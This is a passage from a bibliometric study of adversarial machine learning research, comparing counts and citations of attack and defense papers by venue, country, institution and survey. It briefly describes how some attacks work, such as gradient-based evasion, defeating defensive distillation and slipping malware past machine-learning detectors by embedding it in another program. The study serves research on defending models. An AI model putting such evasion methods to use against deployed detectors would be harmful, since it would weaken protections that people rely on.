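| 2020 | 470 | 35 | 24 | 5.1% |
| 2021 | 644 | 66 | 41 | 6.4% |
| Total | 1,549 | 131 | 88 | 5.7% |

The number of papers in the review rose by 78% in two years, but the proceedings grew by 48%, so most of the increase came from the growth of the conferences. The papers' share of the proceedings rose from 5.3% to 6.4%, but with so few papers a year, that difference could be due to chance.

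The share also depends on the inclusion rule. Counting all 131 candidates would give 8.5% of the proceedings. Counting only the papers that deal mainly with evasion, about 46 of the 88 (52%), would give 3%. The rest of the 88 cover poisoning, stealing models, and working out whether a particular person's data was used in training.

Three percent of a security conference is still a small number of papers. If only 1% of the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 had concerned adversarial examples, there would have been 122 of them, about three times as many as the four security conferences published in 2021 on all kinds of attacks on machine learning. The subject can therefore be more visible to security researchers than to machine learning researchers, even if most of the papers appear outside security conferences.

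The 88 security papers look much like the computer vision literature. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 63% used images in their experiments, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion detection. About 89% looked only at neural networks, even though many working systems use simpler models. About 80% relied on benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers share, and 20% experimented on a real machine learning system.

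One practical reason for this is that real security data often contains information about customers, and Apruzzese and colleagues name privacy as the most common obstacle to publishing such data. Another is that image benchmarks are free to download, and results on them are easy to compare with earlier work. The researchers also stress that each of the 88 papers is legitimate on its own, but they are concerned about what the papers neglect as a group.

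A 2020 competition shows what can result from such neglect. Contestants had to alter 50 malicious programs so that they still worked but got past a set of detectors based on machine learning. The winning team got all 50 past every detector, mainly by embedding the malware inside another program, which required no gradients or optimization. One of those detectors had won the defensive half of the competition after stopping 77% of the altered programs that contestants submitted.

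### Papers outside the leading venues

Counts of papers at famous conferences cover only a small part of some subfields. The clearest example is research on tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks and hospitals keep their records. An adversarial example here might be a fraudulent payment changed from 100 euros to 101 so that a fraud detector lets it through. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, found 53 papers that introduce attacks on tabular data, spread across 46 venues.

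Five of the 53 papers were available only on arXiv, which the review counts as one venue. The other 48 were spread over 45 journals, conferences and workshops, almost all of which published only one. Cybersecurity venues published 14 papers, AI and machine learning venues another 14, and data mining venues eight, with smaller numbers in systems engineering and computer networks. Fourteen of the papers appeared in journals, none of which specialized in AI or machine learning.

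The seven leading conferences discussed above published only five or six of these papers, about a tenth of the literature on attacking tabular models. CCS, NDSS and the IEEE symposium published one each, NeurIPS and ICML published two or three between them, and USENIX Security and ICLR published none. Someone who counted only papers from these conferences might conclude that almost nobody studies the subject.

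Searching by keyword also worked badly. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched four large databases for "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example" and got 853 different papers. Only 22 met the criteria, a precision of less than 3%. The review's other 31 papers came from following citations and from a separate Google Scholar search, so the database search had a recall of at most 42%. Many authors describe their work by its application, such as credit scoring or intrusion detection, and may never use the phrase "tabular data".

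The review covers only attack papers, and its subject is unusually scattered because so many industries use tables. Work on images is more concentrated.

### Countries

The Observatory assigns an article to a country if at least one author works for an organization there. China has the most articles for 2019 to 2024, followed by the United States and India.

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Change, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Its articles among the most-cited tenth |
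|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% | 25.9 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% | 43.3 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% | 11.7 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% | 35.0 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% | 39.8 | 20% |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | +64% | 25.5 | 11% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% | 30.6 | 15% |
| Canada | 867 | 3% | +42% | 26.7 | 13% |
| Japan | 710 | 2% | +12% | 20.7 | 14% or less |
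| Singapore | 641 | 2% | +119% | 44.9 | 22% |

The ranking of countries changed during the six years, which the totals don't show. If each country's output changed by the same number of articles each year, the United States published about 1,060 in 2019, slightly more than China's 980, while India published only about 215. By 2024, China had about 2,010, India 1,070 and the United States 960. On this estimate, China overtook the United States early in the period and India did so near its end. Almost none of the field's growth came from American researchers, though they didn't leave it in large numbers.

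American articles receive more citations on average, partly because they tend to be older. China and India published a larger share of their articles late in the period, so researchers have had less time to cite them.

A few highly cited papers account for most of the remaining difference. The last column of the table draws on a second, smaller set of articles from the Observatory. This set contains about 3,300 articles, a tenth of the total, and is almost certainly the most-cited tenth, because its articles have several times as many citations each. American articles in the set average 226 citations and Chinese ones 129. Outside the set, American articles average about 13 citations, barely more than the 12 for Chinese articles, and Indian articles average between six and seven.

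China's lead may reflect the general distribution of AI research rather than a special interest in attacking AI systems. The United States leads in AI safety research, with 21% of articles to China's 12%, according to ETO, but ETO notes that Chinese organizations are less prominent in AI safety than in other AI-related fields.

### Institutions and companies

Nine of the ten organizations with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences comes first with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences with 355 and Zhejiang University with 341. The academy runs the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, and many researchers list both as their employer, so a good number of articles are probably counted for both. The only one of the ten outside China is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, which is sixth with 282.

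American research on the subject is spread over many institutions. The United States has 18% of all articles, but no American organization is in the top ten. Wuhan University is tenth with 204 articles, so no American university or company can have contributed to more than that, which is about 3% of the American total. The Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to 6% of China's articles.

The Chinese institutions at the top of the list also average more citations per article than China as a whole, which averages 25.9. Their averages range from 31.7 at Xidian University to 57.8 at Peking University, which is above the American average. The many smaller institutions that produce most of China's articles must bring the national average down.

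Companies write only a small part of this literature. Microsoft has the most articles, with 140, followed by Tencent with 128, Alibaba with 125 and IBM with 120. The ten most active companies, five American and five Chinese, took part in at most 836 articles, about 2.5% of the total. Their papers tend to be well cited, and Nvidia's 32 articles average 239 citations. Companies may also do unpublished work on the security of their own products.

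Individual authors are just as dispersed. The 40 papers from August 2026 that Waseda University scores at 90% or more have 175 author credits, and only one name appears twice. A small group of specialists could not have produced these papers, though one month is too short to show how many people return to the subject year after year.

### What the country figures leave out

The national shares overlap because the Observatory counts an article once for every country involved. An article by authors in China, Australia and Singapore adds one to each country's total, whereas fractional counting would add a third. Full counting, the usual method, favors countries whose researchers often collaborate abroad, which probably helps Singapore and Australia more than India. It can also raise their citation averages, since a highly cited joint paper counts in full for every partner.

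If the Observatory includes articles without a known country in the world total, every country's share is too low. For example, if a tenth of all articles had no known country, China's 8,984 articles would be 27% of the total but 30% of those with a known country. The ranking would change only if this information were missing much more often for some countries than for others, which is possible if journals in some places supply poorer records.

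The restriction to English affects China most, and Japan and South Korea to a lesser extent, because researchers there also publish in their own languages. If Chinese researchers had, hypothetically, written another 3,000 articles in Chinese, their share would be 33%. The restriction can also distort growth, because a researcher who switches from a Chinese journal to an English one adds an article to the count without doing more research. Some of China's 105% increase may therefore reflect a change in where its researchers publish.

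## Which papers collect the citations?

A few papers from 2014 to 2018 receive a large share of the citations, and the most-cited ones at security conferences mostly present attacks. One of them was the most-cited paper in computer security in mid-2025, ahead of well-known work on encryption and the anonymity network Tor. Researchers cite attack papers partly because anyone who proposes a defense has to test it, usually against the same few attacks.

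### The most-cited security paper since 1980

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three attacks based on gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Carlini and Wagner presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. By June 2025 it had 11,403 citations on Google Scholar and ranked first in *Influential Security Papers*, security researcher Konrad Rieck's ranking of papers published since 1980. A 2016 paper on training neural networks without exposing individual people's data came second with 8,259.

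Rieck's software took its data from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and from Google Scholar. It covered the four leading security conferences and a second tier that includes EuroS&P and AsiaCCS. Both services limit automated queries, so the software updated each paper's count only about every two months, and any copy of the ranking mixes counts from different months. Rieck ended the ranking in September 2025, after seven years, because Google began putting CAPTCHAs in front of ordinary Google Scholar searches.

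Old papers have had more time to collect citations, so Rieck also compared each paper with the average for its year. If a paper has c citations and the average paper from the same year has a, its score is

100 × (c / a − 1).

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper scored 7,157%, which implies that papers from that year averaged about 157 citations and that theirs had about 73 times as many. It ranked second on this measure, behind a 2024 paper on jailbreaks.

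Google Scholar's citation counts can change for reasons unrelated to new research. The paper on Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, went from 2,102 citations in May 2025 to 2,958 in July. A seven-year-old paper is unlikely to gain 41% more citations in two months, and Google Scholar may have merged separate records of it. A well-known encryption paper lost 100 citations between April and July. Small gaps between papers therefore mean little, but Carlini and Wagner's paper led the second-placed paper by 38%.

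### Seven papers in the top 100

Rieck's *Top-100 Security Papers* includes seven papers on adversarial examples, with citation counts from December 2024 to May 2025. His *Security Papers from the 2010s* has later counts for six of them.

| Rank | Paper | Type | Count in the top 100 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (2017) | attack | 11,001 (April) | 11,403 (June) |
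| 11 | "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" (2016) | attack | 5,120 (December) | 5,452 (July) |
| 12 | "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" (2017) | attack | 4,564 (April) | 4,725 (July) |
| 16 | "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations" (2016) | defense | 3,955 (January) | 4,206 (July) |
| 48 | "Feature Squeezing" (2018) | defense | 2,340 (May) | 2,403 (July) |
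| 68 | "Accessorize to a Crime" (2016) | attack | 2,022 (January) | 2,116 (July) |
| 90 | "MagNet" (2017) | defense | 1,556 (May) | 1,556 (May) |

The second paper presents an attack that changes only the few pixels that matter most to a model's answer. The third presents a way to attack a model whose inner workings are hidden, using a substitute model trained for the purpose. "Accessorize to a Crime" shows that printed eyeglass frames can fool face recognition. Feature squeezing and MagNet are defenses meant to detect adversarial examples before the model acts on them.

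In the top 100, the seven papers have 30,558 citations between them. Carlini and Wagner's paper has 36% of these, and the four attacks together have 74%. The attacks average 5,677 citations each and the defenses 2,617. Much of that gap comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper, but without it the other three attacks would still have 60% of the remaining citations. The later counts give the same shares, 36% and 74%.

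Including poisoning would add two backdoor papers, a defense at rank 84 and an attack at rank 99, and lower the attacks' share to 72%. Including papers below the top 100's cutoff of 1,495 citations could change the share more. For instance, in July 2025 a 2019 defense with a mathematical guarantee had 1,224 citations, and a 2019 attack on text classifiers had 917. Seven top papers can't show whether an ordinary attack paper gets more citations than an ordinary defense paper.

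### Papers at machine learning conferences

Rieck's ranking leaves out most of the papers that founded the subject, because they appeared at machine learning or computer vision conferences. These include the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method. Three others introduced attacks that researchers still use:

- Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *DeepFool*, search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's answer. At each step they treat the boundary between two answers as a straight line and move the input towards it by the shortest route.
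- Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, introduced projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps from a random starting point, and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the permitted budget.
- *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a row.

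Carlini and Wagner's paper ranks first among security papers, but that doesn't make it the most-cited paper on adversarial examples. Ranking all six papers would require counts from the same database at about the same date, and Rieck's series has none for the other five. Counts from different databases are hard to compare because their sources differ. Google Scholar includes preprints and theses, Scopus concentrates on journals, books and conference proceedings, and Crossref relies on the reference lists that publishers supply. The differences can be large in this field because researchers post so much of their work on arXiv.

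Paper Digest, which ranks conference papers by influence, placed DeepFool 11th among the papers of CVPR 2016, a leading computer vision conference, in its March 2026 edition. The ranking gives no citation count.

### How concentrated are the citations?

One common measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. For n papers sorted from least to most cited, with xᵢ citations for the i-th paper,

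G = Σ (2i − n − 1) · xᵢ / (n · Σ xᵢ).

Citations to the seven papers in the top 100 have a Gini coefficient of 0.34. The calculation multiplies each paper's citation count by 2i − n − 1, where n is the number of papers and i is the paper's rank from least to most cited. These multipliers run from −6 for MagNet to +6 for Carlini and Wagner. The coefficient is the weighted sum, 73,510, divided by 7 × 30,558, the number of papers times their total citations.

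The coefficient is modest because all seven papers are highly cited. If we add 93 hypothetical papers with 157 citations each, the average for 2017, it rises to 0.62. The top 1% of papers, here the single most-cited one, would then have 24% of all citations. In Rieck's actual top 100, the same paper has only 3.8%, because the other 99 are also highly cited. A concentration figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the corpus includes papers with few citations.

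No one seems to have published a Gini coefficient of citations for adversarial example research as a whole. Paracha and Arshad (2024) compiled Scopus records on the wider subject for *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*. They offer their data on request, and it might be possible to calculate a coefficient from them.

The data in ETO's *adversarial machine learning*, which covers articles from 2019 to 2024, are enough to calculate a lower bound. ETO's *Documentation* defines "top-cited" articles as the 10% with the most citations in each year, which confirms that the smaller of the two country tables describes the most-cited tenth.

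| Country | Share of its articles that are top-cited | Share of its citations that go to them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 14% | 74% |
| Australia | 20% | 70% |
| United Kingdom | 16% | 68% |
| China | 12% | 60% |
| India | 5% | 47% |

About 12% of the combined articles from the nine countries in both tables receive about 66% of the citations. If citations were spread evenly within the top-cited group and within the rest, the Gini coefficient would be 0.54, the difference between these shares. Any unevenness inside the groups raises it, so the true value is higher. The calculation is approximate because it counts joint articles once for each country.

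The seven famous papers don't explain this concentration, because they all appeared before 2019. Differences in the papers' ages don't explain it either, because ETO picks the top tenth separately for each year. Citations are very uneven in most sciences, so a value above 0.54 doesn't make this field unusual.

### Attacks as standard tests

Carlini and Wagner wrote in their abstract that they hoped their attacks "will be used as a benchmark" for future defenses. By 2018, testing defenses against iterative attacks of this kind was standard practice. Most later defense papers are likely to cite an attack that has become a standard test, because a defense tested only against weak attacks may not be worth much. A new attack paper, however, doesn't have to test every earlier defense.

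An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 1,000 defense papers each test against the same three attacks and compare their results with three earlier defenses, chosen from a pool of 100. The three attacks together receive 3,000 citations, and so do the 100 earlier defenses, but each attack has 1,000 citations while the average defense has 30.

Researchers settled on a few attacks as standard tests. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) named PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method as the two most important. PGD was the usual choice when the limit was on the largest change to any single number in an image, and Carlini and Wagner's method when it was on the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) calls PGD "the standard evaluation", and *How many perturbations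 break this model?* (2022) still lists both as standard for attackers with full access to the model.

AutoAttack partly replaced earlier attacks such as PGD by removing a source of error. PGD's results depend on settings such as step size. In the AutoAttack paper's tests on seven defended image classifiers, varying these settings changed the measured accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, so a researcher could make a new defense look slightly better by choosing poor settings. AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size automatically, and it lowered accuracy on all seven models at least as much as the best hand-tuned setting did. AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples.

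RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defenses, bases its results on AutoAttack. Two of AutoAttack's four components are variants of PGD, so researchers who run it may cite several papers. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), for example, credits Madry and colleagues as well as AutoAttack when it describes the test. It also compares AutoAttack with five older attacks, including the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's.

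Researchers keep using older attacks after stronger ones appear. In 2019, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* described the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool as much weaker than PGD. Yet *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tests its defense against those two, along with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) introduces the same four as background. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the fast gradient sign method is the most widely used test in the literature. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a deliberately simple study that students can reproduce, uses that method and PGD.

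Researchers choose these attacks for convenience and comparability as well as strength. The fast gradient sign method needs a single step and a few lines of code, and its results are easy to compare with those in a decade of earlier papers. As more papers use an attack, later researchers have more results to compare with their own, and so more reason to use it.

Carlini thinks PGD deserved to become the preferred attack. By default, his and Wagner's method ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent and repeated the search up to twenty times to tune its settings. Each refinement improved the results by only about 5% and made the attack slower and harder to understand. PGD omits most of these refinements and works well enough. He also regrets not naming his own attack, since a name would have made it easier to refer to. His paper still collects many citations, which suggests that researchers cite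 it for more than its use as a test, for example as an introduction to the subject.

Zhang offers another reason why attack papers remain influential. Researchers often treat a newly discovered weakness as a basic insight into how models behave, which stays interesting after the attack itself is outdated, but they tend to see a defense as a temporary fix. This is an interpretation, and citation counts alone can't confirm it.

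### Do citations attract more citations?

Papers that already have many citations gain new ones faster, because researchers find them in other papers' reference lists. This process is called cumulative advantage. If nothing else affected citation rates, a paper with twice as many citations as another would gain twice as many new ones each month. Rieck's two sets of counts allow a small test of this prediction.

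| Paper | New citations | Months between counts | Per month | Monthly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 402 | 2 | 201 | 1.8% |
| "The Limitations of Deep Learning" | 332 | 7 | 47 | 0.9% |
| "Practical Black-Box Attacks" | 161 | 3 | 54 | 1.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 251 | 6 | 42 | 1.1% |
| Feature squeezing | 63 | 2 | 32 | 1.3% |
| "Accessorize to a Crime" | 94 | 6 | 16 | 0.8% |

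Citation counts for five of the six papers grew by roughly 1% a month, as cumulative advantage would predict, while the count for Carlini and Wagner's paper grew faster. These rates are approximate because Rieck gives only the month of each count, so the time between counts could be anywhere from one month to three.

The same pattern would appear without cumulative advantage. The six papers were about seven to nine years old. If each had always gained citations at its own constant rate, with more useful papers gaining them faster, a month's gain would be between 0.9 and 1.2% of a paper's total. These figures therefore can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare papers of similar quality that happened to start with different numbers of citations.

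Early papers seem to have an advantage in research on tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the attack papers by application and found one clear leader in several groups. The most-cited paper had 426 citations, while the other highly cited papers in its group had between 50 and 198. Among attacks for tabular data in general, the first had 115 citations and the next ones had between 30 and 52. The most-cited works all appeared between 2018 and 2021. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this partly to the time since publication and partly to the importance of the early work.

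Being first didn't help the papers from before 2013 in the same way. Tekeste's survey of twenty years of research, *AML* (2026), describes a widespread belief that the field began in 2014, which several recent surveys appear to repeat. Carlini admits that he hadn't read the earlier work when he wrote his paper, and that newcomers now use it as an introduction. Readers who take their references from his paper won't find the spam filter research there.

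He gives luck and timing most of the credit for the paper's success, and calls citations "truly a terrible metric of impact". As evidence, he names several older attack papers that he considers about a hundred times more important. One of these introduced return-oriented programming, a way to take over a computer using pieces of its own software. That paper ranks 64th in Rieck's top 100 with 2,091 citations, less than a fifth of Carlini and Wagner's total.

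### A broken defense and a paper with two uses

If researchers cited papers only for methods that work, defensive distillation should have faded after 2016. In this method, a first network learns from ordinary labels, and a second network then learns from the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their raw scores z by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

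pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Training at a high temperature makes the network produce large scores. Suppose there are two possible labels whose scores differ by 200. At a temperature of 100, the network gives the likelier label a probability of 88%. After training, the temperature returns to 1, and the same scores give a probability so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to 100%. The gradient an attacker would follow is then practically zero.

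Carlini and Wagner report that distillation appeared to reduce the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But the adversarial examples remained, and an attack that uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities can find them. The three attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

Nine years later, the defense was still gaining about 42 citations a month, slightly more than its average of just under 40 since publication. It remains the most-cited defense in Rieck's top 100. Some researchers probably cite it as a historical example or a warning, and some may cite it when explaining how Carlini and Wagner broke it. Google Scholar counts citations that criticize a paper the same as those that build on it. The standard-test explanation accounts well for the attacks' citations but not for this defense's.

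Madry and colleagues' paper is hard to put on either side. They describe robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

minimize over θ the average of max J(θ, x′, y), with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The inner part is an attack, in which PGD searches for the changed input x′ that maximizes the model's loss J. The outer part is adversarial training, which adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce that loss. Madry and colleagues present their methods as suitable for both training and attacking networks, and others cite them for both. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, for instance, credits them with a much stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method and with what became the leading defense against gradient-based attacks.

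Classing this paper as an attack or a defense can considerably change the balance between the two. Suppose it had 10,000 citations, an invented figure, and we added it to the seven papers from Rieck's top 100. Attacks would then have 81% of all citations if we classed it as an attack, and 56% if we classed it as a defense.

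## Are there more attack papers than defense papers?

There are probably more attack papers than defense papers, but not by much overall. The most detailed count, which covers all of AI security, has 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper, and a small sample of recent arXiv papers on adversarial examples has about 1.5. Attack papers outnumber defense papers by two or three to one at the leading security conferences, but defense papers are the majority at the leading machine learning conferences.

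### 1,162 papers from 16 bibliographies

Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers among the works cited by 16 SoK papers on the security and privacy of AI. Zhang labeled each work by its main contribution, using its title and the SoK paper's description of it, and checked the abstract only if the label was still unclear. Zhang left out papers in which neither attack nor defense dominated. Many works appear in several bibliographies, so Zhang converted all titles to lowercase, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and counted each resulting title once.

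The ratio of attack papers to defense papers can change considerably depending on how papers that do both are counted. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of more than 80 papers on a related subject, about 54% of the papers deal only with attacks, 35% only with defenses and 11% with both.

| Treatment of papers that do both | Attack share | Defense share | Attack-to-defense ratio |
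|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as defenses | 54% | 46% | 1.17 |
| Count them on both sides | 65% | 46% | 1.41 |
| Leave them out | 54% | 35% | 1.54 |
| Count them as attacks | 65% | 35% | 1.86 |

Zhang's rule avoids the extremes by classifying each paper according to its dominant contribution, but identifying that contribution takes judgment, and the study gives no figure for how often two annotators would agree. If just 63 of the 644 attack papers had been classified as defense papers, the two totals would have been equal.

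### How much depends on two SoK papers?

Zhang also gives the counts for each SoK paper, so readers can test the result. Two of the 16 cite the most attack and defense papers combined and have by far the widest gaps between the two counts. Suya and colleagues' 2024 SoK paper on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers. Li and colleagues' 2023 SoK paper on certified robustness, which covers defenses with a mathematical guarantee, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers.

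| Calculation | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's result, with duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 bibliographies added together | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| The same without the SoK paper on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| The same without the SoK paper on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| The same without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Leaving out any one of the other 14 SoK papers gives a ratio of attack to defense papers between 1.31 and 1.49. Attack papers outnumber defense papers in every case, but by 10% or 92% depending on which of two bibliographies is in the sample.

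The first two rows of the table differ because removing duplicates cuts 143 attack entries (18%) but only 45 defense entries (8%). Surveys on different subjects cite the same attack papers more often than the same defense papers. This fits the citation counts, where a few attack papers serve as standard references.

According to the study's text, 11 of the 16 SoK papers cite more attack papers than defense papers, but its table shows 12. The uncounted one may be a review of quantum machine learning, which cites nearly equal numbers, with 28 attack papers and 26 defense papers. A difference of one matters because the sample is small. If each SoK paper were equally likely to cite more attack papers or more defense papers, at least 12 of the 16 would cite more attack papers about 4% of the time, and at least 11 would do so about 11% of the time.

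Zhang notes that the most attack-heavy SoK papers each cover a particular class of attack, and that defense-heavy ones were usually written to review a particular defense. Grouping all 16 papers by subject shows how strongly subject affects the balance between attacks and defenses.

| Subject of the SoK paper | SoK papers | Attack papers cited | Defense papers cited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
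| A kind of attack | 9 | 537 | 136 | 3.9 |
| A kind of defense | 3 | 54 | 251 | 0.2 |
| Both, or a broader subject | 4 | 196 | 176 | 1.1 |

Attack papers lead overall mainly because there are nine SoK papers on attacks and only three on defenses. If there were six of each, with bibliographies of the same average size and mix, the totals would be about 662 attack papers and 769 defense papers, a ratio of 0.86. Researchers may write more SoK papers about attacks because there is more attack research to organize, but in that case the evidence for an imbalance is the choice of subjects for 16 papers rather than the 1,162 labels.

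None of the 16 SoK papers in Zhang's sample is about adversarial training, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as arguably the most promising line of work on defenses. Adding a review of that subject with, say, 150 defense papers and 20 attack papers would have lowered the ratio of attack to defense papers, before removing duplicates, from 1.40 to 1.13.

### Has the gap grown since 2016?

In Zhang's yearly counts, attack papers begin to outnumber defense papers around 2016. The gap widens between 2017 and 2022, and the largest single-year difference is in 2021. Zhang takes this as evidence against the idea that attacks dominate only while a field is young. If that were true, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured.

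The field has grown so fast that the gap between the numbers of attack and defense papers would have widened even if their ratio had stayed the same. For example, if researchers write 50 attack papers and 40 defense papers one year, and 200 and 160 a few years later, the gap grows from 10 papers to 40 while the ratio stays at 1.25.

The counts fall after 2022, and the two lines come closer together. Zhang warns against reading this as a real decline, because SoK papers take time to write, review and publish, so recent work is missing from their bibliographies. Of the 16 SoK papers, five appeared by 2023, six in 2024 and five in 2025, so a paper from 2024 had little chance of being cited in any but the last five.

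The lag also changes which subjects the counts cover. The two largest SoK papers, on black-box attacks and certified robustness, supply more than a quarter of the entries and can't include work written after they appeared. The five SoK papers from 2025 deal with language models, federated learning and quantum machine learning. The counts for the last years therefore cover different topics from the earlier ones, and they can't show whether the numbers of attack and defense papers on adversarial images have converged.

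### An average of ratios

To broaden the comparison, Zhang added surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and model theft, counting only the attack and defense papers that matched each survey's subject. The average was 2.15 attack papers per defense paper, much higher than the 1.24 from the SoK papers.

The average ratio of attack to defense papers is based on 15 surveys, although the text refers to 21. The appendix lists 24 surveys, of which 21 have a count of attack papers, 19 have a count of defense papers, and 16 have both. The average leaves out one of those 16, a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its training data) with 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Including it lowers the average from 2.15 to 2.03.

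The larger problem is averaging the surveys' ratios of attack papers to defense papers. If one survey cites 20 attack papers and 10 defense papers, and another cites 10 attack papers and 20 defense papers, the totals are equal, but the ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25. The ratio has no upper limit but can't fall below zero, so attack-heavy surveys pull the average up more than defense-heavy surveys pull it down.

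Averaging the ratio across surveys can be misleading. The 16 surveys with both counts average 2.03 attack papers per defense paper but also 1.02 defense papers per attack paper, which would mean that each type outnumbers the other.

Adding up the papers before dividing avoids the problem. The 16 surveys contain 641 attack papers and 442 defense papers, a ratio of 1.45. Zhang's average counts per survey, 41.81 attack papers and 29.32 defense papers, give almost the same ratio, 1.43. Both are close to the 1.40 from the SoK bibliographies, so the apparent jump from 1.24 to 2.15 comes mostly from how the ratio was calculated. Part of the remaining difference from 1.24 may be due to duplicates, which Zhang removed from the SoK papers but which are still counted in the survey totals.

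### Adversarial examples and other subjects

Most of these surveys aren't about adversarial examples. The next table groups by subject the 16 surveys that give both counts. Membership inference, one of the privacy topics, means working out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model.

| Subject | Surveys | Attack papers | Defense papers | Ratio | Range across surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
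| Adversarial examples | 3 | 108 | 83 | 1.30 | 0.60 to 3.57 |
| Language models | 4 | 156 | 86 | 1.81 | 0.81 to 5.13 |
| Membership inference | 3 | 105 | 104 | 1.01 | 0.31 to 1.83 |
| Machine unlearning | 2 | 34 | 74 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 3.33 |
| Deepfakes | 1 | 110 | 30 | 3.67 | – |
| Model stealing | 1 | 76 | 36 | 2.11 | – |
| Speaker recognition | 1 | 29 | 16 | 1.81 | – |
| Federated learning | 1 | 23 | 13 | 1.77 | – |

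Three surveys on adversarial examples differ widely in their ratio of attack papers to defense papers. A 2020 survey of object recognition cites 27 attack papers and 45 defense papers, a ratio of 0.60. The other two cover attacks in the physical world, such as printed patterns that hide a person from a camera. One of them, on surveillance, has a ratio of 3.57, and the other, from 2026, has a ratio of 1.81. Two more surveys of physical attacks list 94 and 86 attack papers, but Zhang gives no count of their defense papers. The only general survey of the five has more defense papers than attack papers, while those with more attack papers cover a specialty in which building the attack is much of the work.

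The imbalance in Zhang's SoK data is partly due to seven papers on privacy and model stealing, which have little to do with adversarial examples. They cite 278 attack papers and 129 defense papers, or 2.16 to 1. The two big SoK papers most clearly about adversarial examples, on black-box attacks and certified robustness, together cite 191 attack papers and 167 defense papers, or 1.14 to 1. Adding a third, on attacks against speech recognition, raises this ratio to 1.23 to 1.

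The table also shows that definitions matter more in some subjects than in others. "Deepfake Generation and Detection" has the most attack papers of any survey, but its 110 "attacks" are presumably ways of making fake images and videos, which can deceive people without making any model fail. Leaving out this survey would lower the ratio from 1.45 for all 16 surveys to 1.29 for the remaining 15.

In newer research on robots and other machines that a large AI model helps to control, the ratio of attack papers to defense papers also depends on what a survey includes. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 58 records of attack research and 61 of defense research up to 15 August 2026, a ratio of 0.95. It also sorts the records by how directly they concern such machines. The core group has 50 attack records and 36 defense records, a ratio of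 1.39. The overall ratio is close to parity because a group of adjacent work, on subjects such as self-driving cars, has three attack records and 22 defense records.

That is a reasonable way to build a survey, since a defense developed for cars may also protect a robot. But it means a ratio can change from 1.39 to 0.95 without any change in the research. Liu and colleagues also warn that the number of papers on a weakness measures how much attention researchers give it, not how likely a real attack is.

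### Which conferences prefer which side?

The ratio of attack papers to defense papers in Zhang's SoK corpus varies widely by venue. Security venues account for 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, a ratio of 2.10. AI venues account for 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. Among the remaining papers, which are preprints or from other venues, defense papers slightly outnumber attack papers, 131 to 123.

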